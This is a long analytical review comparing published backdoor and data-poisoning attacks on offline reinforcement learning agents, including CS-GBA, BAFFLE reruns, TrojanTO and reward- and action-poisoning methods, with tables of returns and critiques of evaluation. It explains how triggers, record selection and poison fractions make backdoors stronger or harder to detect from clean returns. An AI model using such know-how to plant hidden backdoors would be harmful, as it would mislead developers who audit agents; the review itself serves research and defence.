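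IQL and BCQ change less sharply than CQL on Walker2d, and still lose 39% and 47% with the trigger every 20 steps. CQL might resist this schedule because of its pessimism, or because it walks better and recovers more easily. It has no advantage on the ten-step schedule, where it loses 87%, compared with 82% for BCQ and 90% for IQL.

Hopper's collapse to 33 or 35 points needs a different explanation. A well-trained Hopper agent earns about three points per step, so these agents fall within the first few dozen steps at most and encounter the trigger only a few times. Every episode starts from nearly the same standing pose, so a trigger that appears every ten steps always occurs at the same points in the first hop. The result may depend more on that timing than on how often the trigger appears. Shifting the trigger schedule by a few steps would test this.

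The one-time triggers are better evidence for CS-GBA. As with BAFFLE, a trigger that starts at a uniformly random step can reduce the return by only about half on average, even if it always knocks the robot over. CQL on Walker2d loses 42% of its return with 5-step triggers and 48% with 10-step or 20-step triggers. Dividing these losses by 50% suggests that roughly 85% of the 5-step triggers and nearly all of the longer ones end the walk. By the same estimate, about 8% of 5-step triggers end the walk in the BAFFLE rerun.

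### How much normal performance survives?

Zhao and colleagues state that the attack maintains performance in clean environments, but their results tables have no row for unpoisoned agents. They do give a benign level of around 2,000 for CQL on Hopper, close to the poisoned agent's 1,941.

Qiu and colleagues, some of whom also wrote CS-GBA, report Walker2d returns for unpoisoned agents, averaged over five random seeds. They used both medium and medium-replay data but do not label the Walker2d table as either, so the comparison is only rough.

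| Learner on Walker2d | Unpoisoned return | Clean return after CS-GBA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 3,430 | −8% |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,429 | −20% |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,035 | −32% |

If these baselines are appropriate, CQL keeps most of its performance, but IQL and BCQ lose enough that a developer with a reference score could notice.

The IQL result on Hopper is also doubtful. Zhao and colleagues describe the BAFFLE-poisoned CQL agent, with a clean return of 951, as a case of model collapse, but their own poisoned IQL agent has a clean return of only 1,057. In Li and colleagues' experiments on wrong rewards, IQL trained with true rewards on a dataset of the same name scored 57.4, a return of about 1,850, and the logged behavior had a return of about 1,400. Either CS-GBA damaged the agent badly or the learner was performing poorly before the attack, so the drop from 1,057 to 35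 is weak evidence of a hidden backdoor.

### Replacing one part of the attack at a time

Zhao and colleagues ran three ablations on CQL, each replacing one part of CS-GBA with a simpler or older method while keeping the poison fraction at 5%. One picks the records at random, another uses BAFFLE's median trigger, and the third takes its bad actions from an agent trained with an inverted loss, as BAFFLE does.

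| Version | Walker2d: clean | Every 10 | Every 20 | Hopper: clean | Every 10 | Every 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CS-GBA | 3,430 | 452 | 3,166 | 1,941 | 33 | 1,377 |
| Random records | 3,485 | 2,972 | 3,290 | 1,989 | 1,031 | 1,711 |
| Median trigger | 3,195 | 2,741 | 3,021 | 978 | 32 | 929 |
| Inverted-loss actions | 3,284 | 994 | 2,802 | 997 | 33 | 988 |

Choosing records by TD error gives a lower triggered return than choosing them at random in all 18 combinations of task and schedule. These amount to only three separate comparisons, because the six schedules for each task test the same trained agents. The difference is very large on the ten-step schedule, where the return on Walker2d is 452, against 2,972 with random records. Clean return falls by only 1% to 2%.

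Zhao and colleagues do not report how the trigger affects an unpoisoned agent, and its impossible readings could plausibly disturb a walker more than BAFFLE's median readings do. The random-record version gives a partial check. Its agent, trained on randomly chosen poisoned records, receives the same trigger but loses only 15% on Walker2d with the ten-step schedule. Unless poisoning made that agent more resistant, the false readings alone cannot explain an 87% drop. On Hopper, the random-record agent loses 48%, so the readings could account for up to about half of the loss.

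The one-time triggers on Walker2d separate the three parts more clearly. As above, the next table estimates the share of triggers that end the walk as twice the percentage drop in return.

| Version | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CS-GBA | 85% | 97% | 96% |
| Random records | 44% | 82% | 97% |
| Median trigger | 25% | 43% | 63% |
| Inverted-loss actions | 10% | 39% | 66% |

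Zhao and colleagues conclude that picking the right records matters more than the amount of poison. This fits the ten-step schedule, where selecting records by TD error makes the trigger more reliable. If an attacker can hold the trigger for 20 steps, random records work equally well, and the trigger's design and the source of the bad actions matter more than which records are selected.

The evidence for gradient-guided actions is less consistent. On Walker2d with a trigger every 20 steps, inverted-loss actions reduce the return to 2,802, compared with 3,166 for CS-GBA. On HalfCheetah with a trigger every ten steps, they reduce it to 2,281, compared with 2,873 for CS-GBA. HalfCheetah episodes don't end when the agent falls, so actions that lose more reward have a direct advantage there, and actions kept near the logged ones may be too mild.

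### Does the median trigger confuse the Hopper agent?

With the median trigger, the clean return on Hopper falls to 978, about half of the 1,941 under CS-GBA's own trigger. Zhao and colleagues explain that median values lie where the data are densest, so the agent mistakes normal states for triggered ones and misbehaves. By the earlier calculations, a learner that cannot recognize the trigger would also misbehave without it.

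The other two tasks show the same pattern only weakly, with clean returns of 3,195 against 3,430 on Walker2d and 4,702 against 4,726 on HalfCheetah. The same confusion may affect Hopper more because its observation has only 11 numbers and its single leg leaves little room for error.

However, the inverted-loss version keeps the correlation-breaking trigger, and its clean return on Hopper is still only 997. If that trigger isolated the poison from normal states, the choice of bad action should hardly affect clean behavior. Poisoning 10% of the records with the full method gives 937, and the BAFFLE rerun gives 951. Four kinds of poisoning thus give nearly the same return, while the remaining CQL agents on Hopper have returns between 1,820 and 1,989.

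It looks as if CQL on Hopper tends to settle into either a good gait or a poor one, and that various disturbances can tip it into the poor one. Confusing normal observations with the trigger could be one of them, but we can't identify the cause from the clean return alone. A direct test would be to give the agent normal observations close to the median trigger and measure whether its actions shift toward the bad actions.

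### From 5% to 10%

Zhao and colleagues also varied how many records they poisoned and which part of the TD-error ranking they came from, again with CQL.

| Poisoned records | Walker2d: clean | Every 10 | Every 20 | Hopper: clean | Every 10 | Every 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 3,430 | 452 | 3,166 | 1,941 | 33 | 1,377 |
| Next 5% | 3,087 | 1,580 | 3,140 | 1,820 | 47 | 810 |
| Top 10% | 2,382 | 213 | 1,100 | 937 | 34 | 920 |

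Doubling the poison fraction cuts the clean return by 31% on Walker2d and 52% on Hopper. HalfCheetah's clean return barely changes, from 4,726 to 4,696. On Walker2d, the extra poison makes the 20-step schedule effective: the trigger lowers the return by 54% from the already reduced clean return. The attacker can therefore make a sparse trigger work, but only with an agent that walks noticeably worse even when the trigger is absent.

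The amount of poison alone does not explain the damage on Walker2d. CQL still had a clean return of 3,402 in the BAFFLE rerun, which poisoned 10% of records chosen at random. The top 10% by TD error may include most of the log's information about stumbles and recoveries, which the attack overwrites. Training on the dataset with those records deleted and no poison added would show how much of the damage comes from losing them.

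Poisoning the next 5% of the ranking instead of the top 5% weakens the ten-step attack on Walker2d, raising the triggered return from 452 to 1,580, but the attack is still far stronger than with random selection. The top 5% give the lower triggered return in only 13 of the 18 combinations, and the next 5% do more damage to Hopper on the 20-step schedule. The next 5% also reduce clean return more on all three tasks, though the difference on HalfCheetah is only 14 points. We would not see this pattern if influence fell steadily with TD error.

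Zhao and colleagues compared two poison fractions, 5% and 10%, and call the top 5% the optimal balance between stealth and damage. Their results support 5% over 10% when clean return matters, but do not show whether 1% or 2% would do nearly as well. That would be more useful to know for someone defending a shared dataset.

### What the attacker has to know

Zhao and colleagues call CS-GBA a black-box attack, although it depends on a trained Q-network to choose the records and design the actions. The label is reasonable if the attacker trains that network on the public dataset and never sees the victim's network. But in their abstract they refer to following the gradient of the victim's Q-network, which the victim has not yet trained when the attacker poisons the data.

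The attack may depend on how closely the attacker's network resembles the victim's. If both are trained with CQL and the same settings, many of the most surprising records would probably be the same for each, but an attacker using a different algorithm might choose others. None of the ablations changes the algorithm or random seed of the attacker's network, so they cannot measure this dependence. BAFFLE selects records at random, so its selection doesn't depend on the victim's network.

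The paper's text sets the raised reward to the dataset's maximum, but its algorithm uses the 75th percentile. Fifty thousand records with the maximum reward would stand out in a simple histogram, which Gong and colleagues gave as their reason for choosing the 75th percentile. Using the maximum would also give CS-GBA an advantage over BAFFLE unrelated to its three changes. This would not affect the ablations if all versions used the same reward, but it would affect the comparison with BAFFLE.

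Each cell in the results tables is a single average without error bars. The gap between 452 and 2,972 is probably too large to be chance, and the estimates for one-time triggers on Walker2d rise with trigger length, as expected. Small differences could be chance, such as the 28 points between the clean returns of 3,430 for CS-GBA and 3,402 for BAFFLE. Repeated training is most important for Hopper, because one agent switching between a good and a poor gait would change its clean return by about a thousand points.

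## Reruns of BAFFLE and results at lower poison fractions

Two later papers reran BAFFLE as a baseline for their own attacks, both at a poison fraction of 10%. Zhao and colleagues tested CQL, IQL and BCQ, and Wang and colleagues tested TD3+BC, BCQ and IQL. Some of their results differ greatly from those in the original paper by Gong and colleagues. With a 20-step trigger on HalfCheetah, CQL's return falls from 4,700 to 1,710 in the original but from 4,695 to 4,576 in the rerun by Zhao and colleagues. With a 10-step trigger on Hopper, IQL's return falls by 86.3% in the original and by 0.0% in the rerun by Wang and colleagues.

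### Scattered triggers replicate, but long ones do not

Gong et al. and Zhao et al. both report raw returns, so the percentage drop can be calculated the same way for each. The table covers HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where the two papers use datasets with the same names.

| Agent | Every 10 steps: original | Every 10 steps: rerun | 20 in a row: original | 20 in a row: rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
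| CQL, HalfCheetah | 35.1% | 37.3% | 63.6% | 2.5% |
| IQL, HalfCheetah | 37.0% | 27.5% | 64.4% | 2.5% |
| BCQ, HalfCheetah | 43.3% | 22.3% | 56.3% | 2.3% |
| CQL, Walker2d | 34.5% | 60.7% | 52.8% | 36.1% |
| IQL, Walker2d | 56.6% | 58.4% | 55.6% | 32.8% |
| BCQ, Walker2d | 57.3% | 47.3% | 58.9% | 1.8% |
| Average | 44.0% | 42.2% | 58.6% | 13.0% |

With the trigger every ten steps, the averages in Zhao and colleagues' rerun are almost equal to the original ones, although single cells differ by up to 26 points. Their backdoors therefore worked, but the 20-step trigger does less than a quarter of the damage it did in the original.

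Milder bad actions or a poorly learned backdoor would probably have weakened the attack under both schedules. The main difference is more likely in how the evaluators presented the long trigger or what the robot did after it.

On HalfCheetah, CQL normally earns 4.7 points per step. In the rerun, it loses 119 points, the amount it normally earns in 25 steps, so the robot apparently earns little during the 20 triggered steps and then runs normally again. In the original, it loses 2,990 points, the equivalent of 636 steps. The robot may have ended up on its back and been unable to recover, since HalfCheetah episodes continue after a fall. An error in the evaluation code that left the trigger on for too long could also explain the loss. Plotting the reward and the agent's observations for each step after the trigger ends would distinguish these explanations.

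Zhao and colleagues found the mild result in several agents. They trained CQL on seven differently poisoned versions of the HalfCheetah data, and the 20-step trigger reduced return by only 2% to 10% for six of the resulting agents. For the seventh, whose training data had poison in the 10% of records with the largest TD errors, return fell by 28%.

On Walker2d, trigger timing could explain much of the gap, since the original trigger probably appeared early in the episode. CQL's 36% drop in the rerun suggests that about 72% of the triggers ended the walk, if they started at uniformly random steps. If the same triggers had appeared a fifth of the way through the episode on average, the drop would have been about 58%, close to the original 52.8%. But timing can't explain the results for BCQ on Walker2d or for any learner on HalfCheetah, where the long trigger did almost no harm in the rerun.

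### The 10-step trigger on TD3+BC, BCQ and IQL

Wang and colleagues report only plain percentage drops for their rerun, not the returns used to calculate them, so the next table also converts BAFFLE's normalized drops to plain ones. For IQL on Hopper with the trigger every 20 steps, the original results imply a clean return of about 3,570. The weak agent's return is 252, so the normalized drop of 86.3% becomes a plain drop of about 80%.

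| Agent | Original, as printed | Original, plain drop | Rerun by Wang and colleagues | Rerun by Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, Hopper | 75.7% | 70.3% | 26.2% | not tested |
| BCQ, Hopper | 36.6% | 33.8% | 20.9% | other dataset |
| IQL, Hopper | 86.3% | about 80% | 0.0% | other dataset |
| TD3+BC, Walker2d | 30.3% | 28.9% | 11.7% | not tested |
| BCQ, Walker2d | 29.3% | 27.9% | 22.2% | 0.6% |
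| IQL, Walker2d | 27.7% | 25.4% | 15.0% | 30.3% |

All six drops are smaller in the rerun by Wang and colleagues, with an average of 16.0% instead of 44.4%. The choice of measure explains only one to six points of each gap.

For BCQ on Walker2d, the 10-step trigger lowers the return by 27.9% in the original and by 0.6% in the rerun by Zhao and colleagues. These percentages are misleading because the return under the trigger is nearly the same in both, at 2,079 and 2,039. The drops differ because the clean return is 2,883 in the original and only 2,052 in the rerun.

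### What could have caused the differences

The timing of the trigger could account for 30 of the 80 points between the two results for IQL. In the original BAFFLE experiments, IQL on Hopper earned only about a fifth of its normal return under the 10-step trigger, so the trigger must usually have appeared early. Wang and colleagues draw the starting step from the nominal length of the episode, which limits the average drop in return to about 50% for an agent that normally completes the episode.

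If the IQL agent in the rerun usually fell before the step at which the trigger starts, it would hardly ever have encountered the trigger, and its drop in return would be close to zero. Wang and colleagues do not report the agent's clean return, so we can't check whether this happened.

They also describe the rerun's trigger in two incompatible ways. In their comparison of trigger designs, they say the BAFFLE setting fixes three readings at their medians, and they report a 15.0% drop for IQL on Walker2d. In an appendix, they report the same 15.0% drop but say they reproduced BAFFLE with their own trigger, which sets six readings to high values. The original BAFFLE paper reports a corresponding drop of 27.7%, so the 15.0% figure does not come from there either.

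The choice of trigger can determine whether an attack works. In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) attacked Decision Transformers and similar models, which predict the next action from a sequence of recent observations, actions and desired returns. They modified models that were already trained, and counted an attack as successful if every part of the action came close to a chosen target. On HalfCheetah, the success rate ranged from 0% to 91.5% depending on which three readings formed the trigger. In another test, they kept the readings fixed and varied their values. BAFFLE's values had a 0% success rate on both HalfCheetah and Walker2d, while optimized values reached 55.7% and 36.7%, respectively.

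This is a stricter test than measuring lost return, because an agent can fall over without producing the exact target action. The models and the way of planting the backdoor are also different. Still, the test shows that two triggers with the same number of readings can give very different results.

The weak agents also differ. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on only a tenth of the episodes and gave them observations that already contained the trigger, whereas Gong and colleagues used the original observations. A weak agent that never saw the trigger in training may respond to it with less harmful actions.

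For IQL on Hopper, the weak agent may not have been weak enough. Li and colleagues' IQL agent still hopped well after training on the medium-expert data with negated rewards, although that data did not include the records of falls. If the weak agent in the rerun was similarly competent, the trigger would do little harm however well the victim learned the poisoned records.

Dai and colleagues also found that some actions are easier to implant than others. On Walker2d, their attack succeeded at least 99% of the time when the target action set every torque to its maximum or minimum, but only 11% when it set every torque to zero. A weak agent that uses extreme torques might therefore be easier to copy than one that uses moderate torques.

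The dataset version is a less likely explanation. D4RL's robot data comes in several versions, and both reruns use version 0. Gong and colleagues don't name a version, but they checked their agents against the scores in the original D4RL paper, which suggests they also used version 0. IQL's clean return on Walker2d is similarly low in BAFFLE (1,629) and in the rerun by Zhao and colleagues (1,227), while Li and colleagues' IQL earned about 3,600 on a dataset of the same name.

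Gong and colleagues poisoned single records. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that poisons whole episodes, but they don't say which method they used when they reran BAFFLE. Poisoning whole episodes should give the bad action a larger edge but show the trigger in fewer kinds of situations, so the net effect is unclear.

### How much could be chance?

Gong et al. and Wang et al. each average returns over 100 test episodes, but neither group reports repeated training runs for these results. If a trigger started at a random step and always ended the walk, the percentage of return lost per episode would be spread uniformly between 0 and 100. The average over 100 episodes would then have a standard error of about 3 points, and the clean return has its own error. For BCQ on Walker2d, the difference between 27.9% and 22.2% could easily be chance. Variation between test episodes alone cannot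 explain the 44-point difference for TD3+BC on Hopper.

Training adds more noise. A control experiment by Wang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much. They retrained each agent after removing 5% to 10% of the episodes, all of them clean, so the poisoned episodes stayed the same. This changed the number of points lost to a 10-step trigger:

| Agent | Points lost before | Points lost after retraining | Change, relative to the first agent's clean return |
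|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, Hopper | 173 | 244 | 2% |
| BCQ, Hopper | 663 | 405 | 7% |
| IQL, Hopper | 936 | 787 | 4% |
| TD3+BC, Walker2d | 131 | 219 | 3% |
| BCQ, Walker2d | −106 | −303 | 11% |
| IQL, Walker2d | 217 | −154 | 22% |

A negative number means the agent did better with the trigger than without it. On Walker2d, the changes for IQL and BCQ are larger than the gaps between the original and this rerun, so those gaps may not be meaningful. TD3+BC changes much less, so its gaps of 44 points on Hopper and 17 on Walker2d are harder to dismiss. But most of these agents responded only weakly to the trigger, and an agent with a strong backdoor might vary more.

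Dai and colleagues tested BAFFLE at a 10% poison fraction on Decision Transformers, repeating the training with three random seeds and three target actions. On Walker2d, the attack's success rate averaged 32.8%, and the agents kept an average of 58.1% of their clean performance. However, the harmonic mean of the two numbers, calculated separately for each run, averaged 0.000. A harmonic mean is zero only if one of its inputs is zero, so essentially no run produced both a working backdoor and a working agent. The averages would be consistent with about a third of the runs learning the backdoor but losing all normal performance, and the rest keeping most of their performance but never learning the backdoor.

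### Less poison, more damage

Wang and colleagues mainly aim to conceal a backdoor from developers who audit the agent before deploying it. They also train agents from scratch on clean episodes plus a small share of poisoned ones, which provides evidence on poison fractions well below 10%.

The poison shares they list, 2.5% to 5%, refer to a starting dataset from which they removed 5% to 10% of the episodes before this training. The actual fractions are therefore slightly higher. For TD3+BC on Hopper, for example, the poisoned episodes were 2.5% of the starting data and 7.5% was removed, which gives

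$$\frac{2.5}{100-7.5} = 2.7\%.$$

These are fractions of episodes, so the fractions of records may differ slightly. The table compares the drops under a 10-step trigger with those in the 10% rerun from the same paper.

| Agent | Poison fraction | Clean return | Triggered return | Drop | Drop in the 10% rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, Hopper | 2.7% | 3,637 | 2,703 | 25.7% | 26.2% |
| BCQ, Hopper | 5.6% | 3,595 | 1,969 | 45.2% | 20.9% |
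| IQL, Hopper | 5.3% | 2,825 | 1,715 | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| TD3+BC, Walker2d | 5.3% | 3,116 | 2,330 | 25.2% | 11.7% |
| BCQ, Walker2d | 3.2% | 2,654 | 1,777 | 33.1% | 22.2% |
| IQL, Walker2d | 5.3% | 1,438 | 974 | 32.3% | 15.0% |

Less poison did more damage in five of the six cases and about the same in the sixth. The average drop was 33.5%, compared with 16.0% in the rerun.

More poison should not usually weaken a backdoor, and when Zhao and colleagues raised the fraction from 5% to 10% in their own attack on CQL, Walker2d's triggered return fell on all six schedules. Random variation probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the two sets of agents either. The difference averages 17.5 points, and a paired t-test gives about a 1 in 40 chance of a gap this large from independent noise alone. With six agents on two tasks, that is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the sets differed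 in something besides the poison fraction.

The trigger may explain the difference in results, if the rerun used BAFFLE's three median readings. Tuning may also explain it, because Wang and colleagues chose the data mixture separately for each agent and tried several mixtures for three of the six, while the rerun used the same 10% throughout. If results vary a lot between training runs, picking the best of several mixtures makes an attack look stronger than it is.

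As in BAFFLE, the false readings themselves may cause part of the 25% to 45% drop. Wang and colleagues do not report how their trigger affects unpoisoned agents. More poison could reduce that part of the drop, because the agent would train on more examples of acting on the false readings. This would help it stay upright if the weak agent's actions were fairly competent.

These results suggest that an attacker may not need to poison 10% of the data. They don't show how damage depends on the poison fraction, because no two agents in the table differ only in that fraction. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same learner several times at each fraction, with the same trigger and weak agent throughout.

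The agents trained on less poison lose even more when the trigger appears every ten steps. Their drops range from 53.5% to 88.1% and average 75.9%. The largest drop is for TD3+BC on Hopper, which had the smallest poison fraction, 2.7%. In the original BAFFLE experiment, TD3+BC lost 64.6% on this schedule with 10% of its records poisoned.

More frequent triggers do not always cause more damage. IQL on Walker2d loses 32.7% of its return when the trigger appears every 20 steps, but 65.4% when it appears every 50. Both figures come from the same trained agent, so differences in training cannot explain the gap. Either 100 test episodes are too few to give reliable figures for this agent, or the damage depends on which part of the stride the trigger interrupts.

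## What poisoning without a trigger shows about the same learners

A developer who tests an agent before deploying it normally sees only its clean return. An attacker can alter more of the training data unnoticed if the changes barely lower that return, but a sharp drop may reveal the backdoor. Experiments that corrupt a dataset without planting a trigger measure how sensitive a learner's clean return is to tampering, often with the same learners and tasks as the backdoor studies.

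### Random and deliberate errors in 30% of the records

In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) altered 30% of the records in D4RL's medium-replay datasets, one part of the record at a time. They shifted each number in the observations, actions and next observations by a random amount of up to one standard deviation. They replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30, because learners tended to tolerate smaller errors. In a harsher version, they searched within one standard deviation for the change to which a separately trained agent's Q-networks gave the lowest value. For rewards, they flipped the sign.

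The table shows the resulting D4RL scores, averaged over HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. The score before each slash is for random errors and the score after it is for deliberate ones.

| Altered part | Behavior cloning | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 21.5 / 22.9 | 23.7 / 48.3 | 33.5 / 34.4 |
| Action | 25.7 / 11.6 | 50.8 / 19.0 | 63.3 / 31.0 |
| Reward | 23.8 / 23.8 | 57.6 / 38.3 | 59.1 / 57.8 |
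| Next observation | 23.8 / 23.8 | 9.9 / 1.0 | 18.6 / 9.3 |
| Average | 23.7 / 20.5 | 35.5 / 26.6 | 43.6 / 33.1 |

Random errors in the training data lowered IQL's score by 31.2% on average and CQL's by 42.3%, compared with training on clean data. Scores fell by more than 60% for EDAC and MSG, which train many Q-networks and lower their value estimates for actions on which the networks disagree. Yang and colleagues conclude that IQL withstands errors in observations, actions and rewards but not in next observations.

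This pattern favors a backdoor attacker who leaves the next observation unchanged, as CS-GBA does, because changing it would lower IQL's clean return the most.

IQL's lead over CQL is less consistent when the errors are deliberate. CQL's average is low mainly because of HalfCheetah, where it scored between −2.3 and 5.0 for all four types of error. On Walker2d and Hopper alone, CQL averaged 40.0 and IQL 33.5. When Yang and colleagues doubled the size of the errors on those two tasks, IQL led by 46.6 to 22.2 under random errors, but CQL led by 23.6 to 20.8 under deliberate ones.

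### Why weighted imitation helps

Yang and colleagues tested which parts of IQL make it resilient, using Walker2d and Hopper data with random errors in all four parts of the record. Removing the asymmetric regression that trains IQL's value network lowered performance somewhat. Keeping that regression but letting the policy follow the Q-network's gradient, instead of imitating logged actions, cut performance to nearly zero, well below behavior cloning. The weighted imitation therefore contributes most to IQL's resilience. It keeps the policy near logged actions, which are mostly sound, whereas following the gradient of a damaged Q-network can lead the policy to actions that aren't in the data.

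The behavior cloning scores show a limit to this protection. Behavior cloning ignores rewards and next observations, so 23.8 is its clean score. Random errors in the actions did not lower that score, but deliberate errors cut it by about half, to 11.6. Random errors cancel out when a policy averages over many logged actions, but errors that all push toward worse actions shift the average. A weak agent's actions shift it in the same way, so imitation would not filter them out if the learner failed to recognize the trigger.

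A learner can keep a steady clean return and still be vulnerable to backdoors. Behavior cloning lost only 0.4% of its score to random errors here, but it lost 59.9% of its return to BAFFLE's 20-step trigger.

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much value IQL loses to corruption:

$$\text{loss} \le \text{imitation errors} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of records, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $M$, which is at least 1, measures how well the data cover what the imitated policies do. $\zeta$ is the total corruption over all records, counting changes to the learner's targets and, on a logarithmic scale, changes to the action probabilities. The bound implies that the damage disappears as the dataset grows if $\zeta$ grows more slowly than $N$, a condition that isn't met when an attacker poisons a fixed fraction of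 the records.

The bound is also too loose to explain the experiments. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of the square root is $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$, while the values of two policies can differ by at most $200\,R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only if $\zeta/N$ is below 0.0001. Changing one reward by 1 point adds 2 to $\zeta$, so even changes that small would have to affect fewer than one record in 20,000, whereas the experiments altered three in ten.

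False next observations do more harm because they attach the value of one state to another, which produces a few extremely wrong targets. IQL adds to the error by using the lower of two Q-networks' estimates, which keeps pushing the estimates down. Yang and colleagues' modified learner, Robust IQL, limits the influence of very large errors, uses a less extreme estimate from several Q-networks and rescales the observations. With random errors in the next observation, it raised the score from 17.7 to 78.2 on Walker2d and from 1.3 to 51.5 on Hopper. Yang and colleagues did not test Robust IQL against a trigger. A learner that performs this well on corrupted data could make a backdoor harder to notice.

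### Newer tests of the same question

Later work has tried to make IQL more robust. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) adds a training method that favors network weights where small changes barely affect the loss. This improved IQL on HalfCheetah at every tested level of random observation error. *ADG* (2025), which tries to repair corrupted data before training, keeps the 30% corruption rate and also tests datasets cut to 10% and 1% of their size, because corruption does more harm when data are scarce. Results from D4RL's large datasets may therefore understate how much corruption would harm learning from a small robot dataset.

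Yang and colleagues did not test TD3+BC or BCQ. The closest recent evidence on TD3+BC is for ReBRAC, which is built on it. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions with random ones while collecting data for two tasks, moving a cube and steering a four-legged robot through a maze. In the maze, ReBRAC did better than the paper's new learner at 20% and 30% but worse at 40%. If the simulator carried out the random actions, the log records their true consequences, and the test is easier than poisoning.

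### Putting the largest changes where TD error is largest

Qiu and colleagues' attack, global budget allocation, makes small changes to records so that the agent performs badly all the time. Like CS-GBA, it relies on the argument that records with large TD errors influence training most. But instead of picking a set of records and changing each by the same amount, the attacker divides a total budget $C$ among all of them. If $\delta_i$ is the TD error of record $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ the size of the change to it, the attacker solves

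$$\max \sum_i |\delta_i|\,\epsilon_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \epsilon_i^2 \le C.$$

The solution makes each change proportional to the record's TD error:

$$\epsilon_i = \sqrt{C}\,\frac{|\delta_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}}.$$

Suppose 99 records have a TD error of 1, one has a TD error of 10, and $C = 1$. Changing every record by 0.1 gives a total of 10.9. The proportional solution changes the record with the large error by 0.71 and each of the others by 0.07, for a total of 14.1. The difference between the two totals grows as the TD errors become more uneven.

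Qiu and colleagues compare this attack with three simpler ones on Walker2d. The table lists returns without a trigger at the most damaging setting.

| Learner | Unpoisoned | Random noise | Chosen changes, random records | Chosen changes, largest TD errors | Global allocation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 3,152 | 2,129 | 929 | 681 | 81.7% |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,751 | 1,653 | 652 | 522 | 82.5% |
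| IQL | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,587 | 1,291 | 1,197 | 32.7% |

They label this setting (0.01, 0.5) and the mildest one (0.1, 0.05), without defining the two numbers. The product of every pair is about 0.005, which suggests that one number is the share of records altered and the other is the size of each change, so that the average change stays the same. The share probably comes first, because the opposite order would give the most damaging setting the smallest squared budget (the share times the square of the size). If so, (0.01, 0.5) means changing 1% of the records by 0.5 each, and its squared budget is ten times that of the mildest setting, where the losses are only 27.6% for CQL, 20.2% for BCQ and 14.2% for IQL.

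Even so, global allocation changes every record with a nonzero TD error, so for this attack the pair can only set the total budget. The 81.7% loss is therefore not the effect of poisoning 1% of the data.

IQL starts with less than half of CQL's return, so its return has less room to fall. That does not explain the whole difference, because IQL also ends with the highest return of the three. But its starting return is low for IQL, as it was in the backdoor studies. A slow, shuffling gait may be harder to disrupt than a fast one, so a fair comparison would need an IQL agent that walks as well as the CQL agent.

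The attacks don't rank as consistently as Qiu and colleagues claim. At one setting, CQL scored 859 points after equal changes to the records with the largest TD errors, lower than its 924 under global allocation. For IQL at the three mildest settings, changing random records did more damage than changing those with the largest TD errors. TD error may be a poorer guide to a record's influence when the learner imitates the data.

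CQL's result here contrasts sharply with its result under CS-GBA, which changed high-error records much more drastically but left most of CQL's clean return on Walker2d intact. This is probably because CS-GBA's trigger sets the poisoned records apart, whereas Qiu and colleagues' altered records still look like ordinary walking, and their errors spread to it. A well-separated backdoor therefore reduces clean return less than a learner's sensitivity to untriggered poison would suggest, and a developer who uses CQL cannot count on a drop in clean return to reveal the backdoor.

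### Altering only the rewards

*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) changes only the rewards. In its policy contrast attack, the attacker trains a bad policy on inverted rewards, then trains five good policies. The attacker gives higher rewards to logged actions close to the bad policy's choices and a low reward to those close to a good policy's choices. A conservative learner is trained to find the best policy the data support, so the attacker tries to make a bad supported policy look best.

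The attacker never uses the victim's algorithm and changes the rewards by the same total amount as flipping the sign of a random 30% of them would.

| Dataset | Learner | No attack | Random 30% flipped | Policy contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 |
| hopper-medium-expert | TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 |
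| walker2d-medium-replay | IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 |
| walker2d-medium | CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 |
| hopper-medium-replay | CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 |

These scores can't be used to rank the learners, because each dataset was tested with only one learner. IQL loses 15% on one dataset and 60% on another, and CQL's losses range from 11% to 64%. The two largest losses are on replay data, which is of mixed quality and so supports bad policies that the attacker can promote. The policy contrast attack is not always the strongest. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, an attack adapted from online learning, which promotes a randomly chosen policy, cut IQL's score even lower, to 1.7.

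Xu and colleagues also ran TD3+BC, CQL, ReBRAC and AWAC on the same poisoned Hopper data. AWAC, another weighted-imitation learner, kept by far the most performance, which supports Yang and colleagues' explanation. But AWAC, like behavior cloning, did badly under BAFFLE's 20-step trigger.

The experiments also supply a result that was missing for anyone training a weak agent. TD3+BC scored only 13.1 and 16.9 on its two datasets when all the rewards were inverted.

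### Altering only the actions

*Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation* (He, Yu and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) proposes an attack for logs without rewards, such as recordings of human drivers. The attacker trains a scoring network to distinguish a small set of expert actions from those in the dataset and uses its scores in place of rewards. The attacker then estimates each action's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much one member adds to a group's total, averaged over all the groups it could join. Here, the group is a set of steps from one trajectory. A generative model supplies replacements for the highest-valued actions.

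| Task (medium-expert data) | Learner | No attack | Random choice of actions | Chosen by Shapley value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | BCQ | 86.7 | 24.8 | 23.2 | 73% |
| HalfCheetah | CQL | 92.8 | 43.4 | 18.7 | 80% |
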